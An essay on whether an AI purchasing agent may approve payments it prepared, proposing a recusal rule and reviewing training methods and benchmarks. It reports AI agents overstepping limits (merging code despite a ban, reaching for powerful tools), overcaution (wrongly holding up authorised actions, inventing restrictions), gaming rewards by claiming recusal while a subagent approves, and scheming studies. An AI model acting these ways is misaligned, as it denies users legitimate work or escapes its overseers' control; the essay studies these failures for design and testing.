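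When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. Suppose the finance director tells the agent on Monday not to approve its own payments, and the manager tells it on Tuesday, in the same conversation, that it may. Both are users, so the manager's instruction would take precedence if the rule were applied mechanically. OpenAI also asks models to consider the intent behind instructions and to seek confirmation before costly actions when something seems wrong, so a careful agent might still stop. The company can avoid relying on the agent's caution by putting the director's ban in its developer instructions.

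OpenAI also requires an agent to work within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money, time and access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. The scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. The agent must ask before going beyond the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

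A company could use the scope to state whether the agent may approve its own payments. Without such a statement, "pay the suppliers by Friday" leaves the same uncertainty as in case B. OpenAI prohibits several high-risk activities, such as creating subagents and self-modification, unless someone explicitly authorises them, but its examples don't include self-approval. Subagents must keep to the scope of the agent that started them.

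Within the scope, an agent should limit side effects and prefer actions it can reverse. OpenAI counts spending money, expanding permissions and delegating to a subagent as side effects. An agent that rewrote an approval rule to release an £18,000 payment would cause at least two of these.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 Model Spec with its predecessor and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. But OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root level, where nobody could override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI also added a note that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or other indirect action. That would rule out using a subagent or a second account to approve a payment that the agent may not approve directly.

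Under a new section on oversight, models should report evidence that oversight of them has been compromised. One account holding both roles might count as such evidence, although the section is mainly about people's ability to correct and shut down AI systems.

Two other changes could affect case B, where company policy does not address self-approval. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. One of the updated Model Spec's five values, care, includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Separation of duties is such a norm in accounting, so the value of care gives an agent some reason to recuse itself. That reason is weaker in a three-person firm, where accountants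 would expect some sharing of roles.

None of these provisions, from either company, settles whether an agent may approve a payment that it prepared.

### A fixed rule or a judgement?

The rule could be a fixed one, such as "never approve an action that you prepared", or a standard that relies on judgement, such as "approve your own action only when a sensible colleague would see no problem". An auditor could check whether an agent had followed the fixed rule by comparing the preparer's and approver's names on the payment record. To check the standard, the auditor would have to reconstruct what the agent knew and decide whether its reasoning was sensible.

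Askell and Carlsmith generally favour judgement, because rules don't cover every situation and cause harm when a model follows them rigidly. They favour rules in three circumstances, and self-approval falls fairly clearly under two of them.

- **Judgement may not be reliable enough.** Self-attribution bias makes an agent a poor judge of whether its own payment needs a second check.
- **Flexibility may invite manipulation.** A manager who wants a payment released could keep supplying reasons until the agent found one persuasive. Under a fixed rule, a better argument would make no difference.
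- **Errors may be so costly that predictability becomes critical.** This is true of some payments, but not of a £50 order for printer paper.

They also worry about what else a model learns from a narrow rule. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does not serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. A model trained never to approve its own work, even when the finance director has properly allowed it, could conclude the same. Explaining the reason for the rule and allowing valid exceptions should reduce that risk.

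A fixed default with limited room for judgement is probably best. The agent should not decide whether its own payment is good enough to skip a second check. It can still judge whether a message is ambiguous, who would make a suitable approver, and how to explain the problem.

Whoever writes the rule must also decide where the default sits in the chain of command. OpenAI distinguishes defaults that can be overridden only explicitly from guidelines that context alone can override. Choosing between the two would largely determine what happens in cases C and D.

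| Level of the default | Who can override it | Effect on self-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | The agent recuses itself even in case C |
| System | Only OpenAI | The company still can't waive it |
| Developer | The company that deploys the agent, explicitly | The company can waive it or name someone who may |
| User | The company or any user, explicitly | The manager in case D can waive it |
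| Guideline | The company or any user, even implicitly | The agent might treat its approver role as permission |

The developer level suits the informed-permission policy best. The company would still have to name the finance director in its instructions, because otherwise her messages would rank no higher than the manager's.

Agents may break even a well-placed rule. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes two rules he wrote for the agents that produce most of the code for his product, Whelk. One banned comments in the code, and seven weeks later the agents had added about 1,200. The other banned agents from merging changes, and on 24 September an agent merged a change. Four days later he set the server to block merges by agents, and when he wrote in mid-November, no agent had merged a change since.

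His ban was easy to enforce because it had no exceptions. To enforce a rule that allows informed permission, the software needs a record of who has permitted what.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration, written for a company to include in an agent's instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted it.

> 1. This rule applies when an action needs approval and you, or an agent you direct, proposed or prepared the action. Check the system's record of who prepared it as well as your own memory.
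> 2. Do not approve the action, even if your account lets you. Say that you prepared it, name a suitable approver if you know of one, and hand over the evidence. Then continue with the rest of the task.
> 3. You may approve the action if someone entitled to waive the requirement has permitted this, knowing that you prepared it and that nobody else will check it. Their permission may cover one action or a stated kind of action.
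> 4. Confirm that person's entitlement from a record that neither you nor they can change. If you can't, ask someone whose entitlement you can confirm.
> 5. When you approve with permission, record that you prepared and approved the action, and who permitted this.
> 6. Do not stop anyone else from approving the action. Do not change the approval rule or your own access, use another account, or choose an approver that you control.
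> 7. In an emergency, you may approve only the steps that the organisation has authorised in advance for that kind of emergency.

The first clause mentions the system's record because an agent can lose track of its own work. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it. A purchasing agent could then find the £18,000 payment in the queue and not remember preparing it. The record can also be wrong. At Manji's company, GitHub attributed work by agents to the people whose logins they used, so an agent should check both the record and its own memory.

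The ban on stopping other people keeps recusal from becoming a veto. If a colleague with the right authority reviews and approves the payment, the agent should not block it just because the agent would have decided differently. This fits OpenAI's instruction that models must not take on the role of enforcing laws or morality. The agent can tell the colleague about a suspicious bank account, and the colleague then decides.

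The permission clauses work best if the company keeps a written record of waivers. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends something similar for agents that do security work. Each row of his table covers one workflow and includes how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, and when the grant expires. OpenAI suggests recording an agent's scope in a similar form, with fields for its tools, maximum spending and time limit. For case C, the finance director's entry might look like this:

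| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Approve supplier payments that it prepared |
| Limit | £20,000 for each payment |
| Exclusions | New suppliers and changed bank details |
| Who gave permission | The finance director |
| Who answers for losses | The finance director |
| Expiry | 31 March |

The payment system could read this entry and block anything outside it. The agent would then need its own judgement only for problems nobody anticipated when writing the entry.

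### Applying the rule

The table gives the rule's answers for the four versions of the £18,000 payment, a developer who works alone, and an emergency.

| Situation | What the agent does | Where the answer is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A: policy requires a second party | Recuses itself and passes the payment on | Nowhere, if another approver exists |
| B: policy is silent | Recuses itself and asks | It may be unclear who can answer |
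| C: the finance director has waived the rule | Approves and leaves a note | The permission may be old, or the payment unusual |
| D: a manager without the right has waived it | Checks the record, then recuses itself | If there is no record, the question may cost more than it saves |
| Lone developer tells an agent to merge its own code | Merges it and leaves a note | Customers may be relying on a second check |
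| Emergency with no approver available | Takes only steps authorised in advance | Waiting may cause more harm than acting |

In case B, the third clause assumes somebody is entitled to waive the requirement, but a policy that doesn't cover self-approval may not name anyone. The agent could ask whoever is responsible for the payment process, which in a small firm is probably the owner. In a larger company, the finance director and the head of purchasing might each think the decision is theirs. The agent should not pick the one who seems more likely to agree. It can send both the same question and leave the payment unapproved until they settle it.

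Case C is simple while the payment is routine. But suppose the director gave permission in January, with no expiry date or exclusions, and the supplier's bank details change in June. The permission as written still covers the payment, but she may not have had changed bank details in mind. Permission to approve payments also doesn't oblige the agent to approve every one. The agent should ask about this payment, and it can still approve the others.

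In case D, the rule gives the right answer if the company has a reliable record. Without one, the agent would have to ask the finance director about every manager's message, even for £200 purchases, where asking can easily cost more than it saves. The company can avoid this by requiring no approval for small purchases, so that the rule does not apply to them.

A lone developer has no disagreement with a finance director to resolve. If the code repository does not require approval, the agent can merge its own changes without approving anything, so the rule does not apply. If it does, the developer can give informed permission.

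If the developer instead asks the agent to switch off the approval requirement, the sixth clause forbids the agent from doing so, even though the developer owns the repository and could change the setting in a minute. An exception for owners would be more convenient, but it would let someone who had stolen the owner's login use the agent to remove the requirement. The inconvenience seems acceptable because people rarely change the setting.

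A harder problem arises if the developer has promised customers that someone reviews every change. An agent that didn't know about the promise would follow the rule correctly and still help the developer break that promise.

The emergency clause is the most questionable part of the rule. Suppose an agent that protects a company's systems finds that an attacker is downloading customer records through a stolen login. The agent prepares to block the login, which requires approval. The agent's account has the approver role, and nobody on call answers. If the company has authorised such blocks in advance, the agent can block the login. Otherwise it must keep calling people while the attacker takes the records.

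Blocking a login is easy to undo, so waiting for approval seems wrong. A more permissive clause could let the agent approve any reversible step that prevents serious harm when no approver can respond in time. This would fit OpenAI's preference for reversible actions but conflict with the 2025 requirement to stay within the agreed scope even when going further seems better for the user.

Attackers could also exploit a more permissive clause. Someone could fake an attack to make the agent block the finance director's login, then send a fraudulent invoice while she was locked out. The danger is more direct for payments, because a fraudster could claim that a supplier will stop deliveries unless it is paid within the hour. A company could reasonably allow the exception for blocking logins but not for payments, provided it decides this before an emergency.

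The rule also leaves a gap when the company's own software starts a new instance of the same model to approve the payment. The purchasing agent didn't use that instance to prepare the payment and doesn't direct it, so the rule allows the approval even if the new instance repeats the agent's mistakes. Extending the rule to every instance of the same model would close this gap but would also rule out a useful check when the new instance has independent evidence. No wording can guarantee independence, so the company has to test the approver it chooses.

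## How could the disposition be trained and tested?

No published study appears to have trained an agent to recuse itself from approving its own actions, or tested whether one would. But researchers have trained models to follow written principles, to ask for help and to avoid access they don't need. They have also tested whether agents can tell authorised from unauthorised work. These results suggest that developers could probably teach an agent to recuse itself. Teaching the same agent to keep approving the payments it can properly approve looks harder.

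### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to put a rule like the example above into the agent's system prompt, which requires no training data or reward.

Models follow such rules well when the rule settles the case. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies on when to act and when to ask, and they were 97% to 100% accurate. Their few mistakes were needless questions, asked when a case mentioned something like a legal hold. A general instruction leaves more to the model's judgment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that models told to require approval for dangerous actions often did not, while some also asked about harmless ones. "Do not approve a payment if the system lists you as its preparer" is therefore a better instruction than "be careful with approvals".

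Vague wording can also lead agents to invent rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes agents write when handing over a task. A prompt containing the line "Some actions need approval" led some agents to write down restrictions that nobody had imposed. A more specific sentence cut the share of notes with invented restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%. On new tasks, the share fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still requested about as many of the approvals they needed. An invented restriction could do lasting harm because whoever takes over the task may read it as company policy.

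Instructions also become less effective when the permitted route fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) let agents choose between narrow tools and more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. In 544 scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five. It switched to one in another 13 after one narrow tool returned a temporary error, and in 35 more after two did. Prompt instructions only partly prevented this. A purchasing agent whose usual approver doesn't reply might similarly use its own approver role.

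A prompt has no effect if the agent never receives it, as could happen with the written corrections at Bashi AI. Training can instead build the behaviour into the model.

### Example conversations

Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Here, each example would be a whole task. The agent might prepare 20 payments, find one in the approval queue, look for a waiver, find none, hand the payment to a colleague and carry on. Other examples would show it approving a colleague's payment, or approving its own with valid permission and leaving a note. Without these, the agent could learn to decline approvals in general.

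The examples should include calls to the payment system, because a written refusal may not stop the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models with tools carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training did not reliably control the models' tool calls, and a model could refuse a request in writing after making the call. An agent trained this way might release the £18,000 and then explain that it should not approve its own payments.

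Training a model on examples of the right behaviour is often not enough. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people and committing similar acts in fictional workplaces. They trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refrained from such acts, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

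They then tried examples in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These worked as well as their largest set of workplace examples, with about 1/28 of the data. A similar set for self-approval might include an office manager who asks whether she may approve her own expenses because the software lets her. The assistant would explain who relies on the second signature and who could waive it.

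These advice conversations contained no tool use, yet they changed how the model used tools. This seems to conflict with the studies of written refusals. Perhaps the advice taught the model reasons for a decision, while the refusals taught it particular wording. The studies also used different models and tasks, so a developer would be wise to include both advice and tool use.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make up a fact it should check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained their small model to begin by stating how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, and its share of correct decisions fell from 100% to about 84%. A purchasing agent might learn to write "the record shows that I prepared this payment" without opening the record. Some training examples should therefore omit the record and show the agent responding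 that it can't tell who prepared the payment.

### A written specification and its reasons

A developer can also train the model on documents that state a rule and explain it. Li, Wichers and colleagues did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) before fine-tuning on example conversations.

In one experiment, two copies of a small model were given specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One specification attributed them to affordability and the other to pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability specification preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other favoured pro-American political positions. Examples of recusal are just as ambiguous, since an agent could learn from them either that payments need a second judgement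 or that it should avoid blame.

Li and colleagues also tested agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Documents and examples together reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

The content of the specification mattered too. One model trained on bare rules reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. An agent might similarly cite the recusal rule to hold up a payment it disagrees with. The documents should therefore explain why a second approver matters and why the finance director may sometimes do without one.

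Another method trains the model to reason about a specification before it acts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used it to discourage models from secretly breaking rules. They trained the models on a narrow set of situations and tested them on 26 evaluations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions by the o3 model, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. In conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell proportionally less, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

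The trained models were also better at recognising tests. When researchers removed that recognition from a model's reasoning, it acted covertly more often. An agent might likewise learn to recuse itself only when a payment looks like part of a test.

One clause in OpenAI's specification required the model to assume that an uncertain case broke the rules. This makes sense for deception, which is seldom justified, but it would work poorly for self-approval. In a payment rule, it would make the agent recuse itself over any slight doubt about the finance director's permission. The large improvements from this kind of training would not reveal the problem, because they are measured only by counting bad actions. A model that had become timid about everything would score just as well.

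### Reinforcement learning in a simulated workplace

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tasks that train a model on self-approval would need a simulated company with a payment system, a written policy and a record of waivers. Other models could play the staff, some of whom would reply slowly or grant permission without the authority to do so.

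The closest training experiment taught a model when to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and removed or confused several essential facts in each. The model could ask a simulated person about them, and the reward had two parts:

- Each question about a real gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question cost 0.1.
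- At the end, the model earned up to 1 point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

A model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also helped with the other, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask. The penalty for needless questions didn't stop it from asking useful ones.

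In these tasks, as in many conflicts of authority, the problem often became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description. A simulated workplace should likewise let the agent find its own payment in the queue instead of announcing the conflict at the start.

The reward must also count a proper handover as finished work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a small model with a reward that weighted completing the task at 0.60 and correctly referring a decision to someone else at 0.10, and deducted for using too much access. Suppose a developer copied those weights and counted a payment as complete only once the money had been sent. An agent that recused itself would gain 0.10 but lose 0.60, so it would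 learn to approve its own payments.

The penalties for the two kinds of error also need to be in proportion. Let *M* be the penalty for a missed conflict, *N* the penalty for a needless recusal, and *q* the chance that the agent has a conflict and no valid permission. The agent does better by recusing itself when

*q* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

With equal penalties, the agent should recuse itself when *q* is above 50%. If the penalty for a missed conflict is 99 times the penalty for an unnecessary recusal, the threshold falls to 1% and the agent will recuse itself on very weak evidence. A developer who sets *M* very high to be safe will therefore train an overcautious agent.

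The agent might also learn to say it is recusing itself without doing so. If the scoring software looks for the words "I recuse myself", the agent can write them and then have a subagent approve the payment. The software should instead check who released the money and whether an independent approver received the evidence. If each recusal earned a bonus, the agent could prepare extra payments just to decline to approve them, so the developer should score the whole task rather than each recusal.

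Developers can combine these methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if the reward encouraged it.

### The closest existing benchmarks

The closest existing test is *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026). It has 100 tasks, 16 of them about payment fraud, and each task has an authorised and an unauthorised version. In nearly every task, the request is the same in both versions, and a fact stored in the company's systems determines whether it is authorised. For example, an agent receives an invoice from a new recipient whose verification succeeded in one version and failed in the other. To pass, the agent must complete the authorised version and cause no harm in the unauthorised one.

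GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 11 model configurations, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. They failed in different ways. Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of the authorised requests. Neon refused or deferred only 7.3% of them, but in 34.3% of the unauthorised versions it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to.

Across all the models, agents never looked up the deciding fact in about two-thirds of the failures on authorised requests. In a separate set of tasks, Zhao and Lin told agents which checks to make but not what the checks would show. On tasks with protected records, this raised four models' success rates from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. A company might therefore prevent many errors by telling its purchasing agent to look up who prepared each payment and whether a waiver covers it.

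*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of cases that differed only in who had given an instruction or what the user was allowed to do. Given that information, the models passed 49% of the pairs on average but still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive. Software that blocked every unauthorised action would have raised the pass rate only to 63%, because it can't make an agent do authorised work. Similarly, a company can block self-approval from outside the model, but that won't stop the model from recusing itself needlessly.

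Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, also found that excessive caution was the more common error. They showed 30 model configurations 106 workplace decisions and asked whether each action should go ahead. The models wrongly held up 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In a scenario modelled on Australia's Robodebt scandal, all 30 stopped an unlawful batch of welfare debt notices, but 24 also stopped a single notice that had passed every legal check. Models could make the same mistake with a payment that resembles improper self-approval but has the finance director's informed permission.

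Those models judged actions described to them, and their judgments may not predict what they would do themselves. In Pochampally's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but it stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% when it carried out the task with tools. All ten models asked less often when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but a test of recusal should have the agent carry out the task.

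*TenetBench* (2026) built 3,433 tasks from Russian professional codes of ethics and paired each with a harmless version. Models followed the codes least well on conflicts of interest and on procedure. The models' rankings mostly reflected how readily they declined requests, so a high score may not mean that a model understood the conflict.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) examined recommendations that could benefit a model's boss. In one example, cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 and push a company's income over the target for its chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Models could disclose the bonus and still treat it as a business reason for the decision. A purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by noting that it had prepared a payment and then citing its own preparation as a reason to trust the invoice.

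None of these benchmarks varies who proposed the action, so testing for self-approval needs a new set of pairs.

### A test with matched pairs

The new test could use a simulated company like DeputyBench's and change one fact at a time.

| Fact that changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the payment | A colleague did, so the agent approves it | The agent did, so it recuses itself |
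| Whether a second approver exists | A colleague has the role, so the agent hands over the payment and evidence | Nobody else has the role, so the agent reports the gap and continues with other work |
| Whether permission was informed | The finance director knows the agent prepared the payment, so it approves and leaves a note | She doesn't know, so it recuses itself and asks |
| Whether the conflict is stated | The task message says that the agent prepared the payment, so it recuses itself | Only the payment record says so, and the agent still recuses itself |

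The agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always recused itself would fail every pair whose versions differ in who proposed the payment or whether permission was informed.

The agent has to prepare the payment itself, because self-attribution bias mostly appears when a model judges its own work in the same conversation. The tester could save the conversation after the agent prepares the payment and continue it twice, once with that payment in the queue and once with a similar payment from a colleague. Swapping the amounts and suppliers between runs would show whether the agent was responding to those details rather than to who prepared the payment.

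Some cases should include misleading wording. For example, an email might warn of a "conflict of interest" in a colleague's payment, while the agent's own payment arrives without comment. Pochampally showed why this matters with a simple rule that looked for certain words. The rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs.

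To find the cause of an error, the tester could repeat each pair with more help, as Zhao and Lin did. If a reminder to check the preparer and the waiver fixes the error, the agent could apply the rule but hadn't checked those facts on its own. If the agent still fails when the prompt supplies them, it either misunderstands the rule or doesn't follow it.

The test should produce five scores:

- **Missed conflicts:** the share of payments it had no authority to approve that the agent approved anyway.
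- **Needless recusals:** the share of payments it was authorised to approve that the agent declined.
- **Honest disclosure:** the share of cases in which the agent accurately recorded who prepared the payment, who approved it and who gave any permission.
- **Remaining work:** the share of its other payments that the agent handled correctly.
- **Consistency:** the share of pairs that the agent handled correctly in all five of five runs.

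Combining these measures into one number could hide the fact that an agent catches every conflict by refusing to pay anyone. Pochampally recommends reporting measures separately for a similar reason, and *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports useful work, unsafe behaviour and excessive refusal separately.

A test of disclosure is fair only if the agent has somewhere to write. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a written procedure that conflicted with a user's stored preferences. Agents settled the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they wrote no text. The study attributes this to a response format that left no place for an explanation. The simulated payment system should therefore have a field for notes.

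The test should also continue after another approver replies. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that three models left seven of 300 approved tasks unfinished, but never went ahead with a rejected one. A test that checked only whether the models stopped after a rejection would have missed those seven.

Repeated runs matter because an agent that handles a pair correctly 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting it right in all five of five independent runs. Serdar and Mertayak also ran every case five times, and found that a model's majority answer could be right even when its answers varied between runs.

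Most of the scoring can rely on the payment system's records, but people may still need to decide whether a permission was informed, and some of those cases will be disputed. In a sample from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), an automatic judge and a human reviewer agreed 97% of the time on whether an agent had exceeded its authority, though they could differ over how broadly to read the agent's instructions. Testers should check such cases by hand and report how often reviewers disagreed.

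### Why rare conflicts produce many false alarms

If real conflicts are rare, even an agent that scores well on tests can make mostly needless recusals. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 approvals, of which 100 involve a conflict without valid permission. If it catches 90% of those conflicts and recuses itself needlessly in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, it makes 90 correct recusals and 495 needless ones, so only about 15% of its recusals are correct. It also misses ten conflicts.

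If *b* is the share of approvals with a real conflict, *s* the share of conflicts the agent catches and *f* its rate of needless recusal, the share of its recusals that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same agent would look much better in a workplace with more conflicts.

| Real conflicts in 10,000 approvals | Correct recusals | Needless recusals | Share of recusals that are correct |
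|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3,500 | 3,150 | 325 | 91% |

The last row has the same proportion of conflicts as the manager's queue in the earlier example, where the agent had prepared 14 of the 40 payments.

At ten minutes each, handling the 495 needless recusals in the first row would take more than 80 hours. They could also make the approver less attentive to the 90 necessary ones. Astra's 31.8% refusal rate on DeputyBench would produce about 3,150 needless recusals among the 9,900 other approvals, although ordinary payments are probably easier than the benchmark's tasks.

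Matched pairs can hide this problem because they often contain as many conflicts as proper approvals. Training on them could also teach the agent to expect conflicts too often. Suppose a clue is four times as likely to appear when there is a conflict as when there isn't. If half the training cases are conflicts, a case with the clue has an 80% chance of being one. In a workplace where 1% of approvals are conflicts, the chance is about 4%. Developers should therefore include many ordinary approvals in the training data.

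The test also needs many ordinary approvals to measure a low rate of needless recusal. If an agent makes no needless recusals in 300 independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would make 99 needless recusals in the example, compared with 90 correct ones.

Looking up who prepared each payment would reduce the problem much more than a small improvement in the agent's judgement. Suppose the agent prepared only 300 of the 10,000 payments and has valid permission to approve 200 of those 300. If the payment system identifies the ones it prepared, the agent can approve the other 9,700 without considering recusal. At the same error rates, it would recuse itself correctly from 90 of the 300 and needlessly from only ten. It could still use its memory as a backup to catch payments it had prepared through another account.
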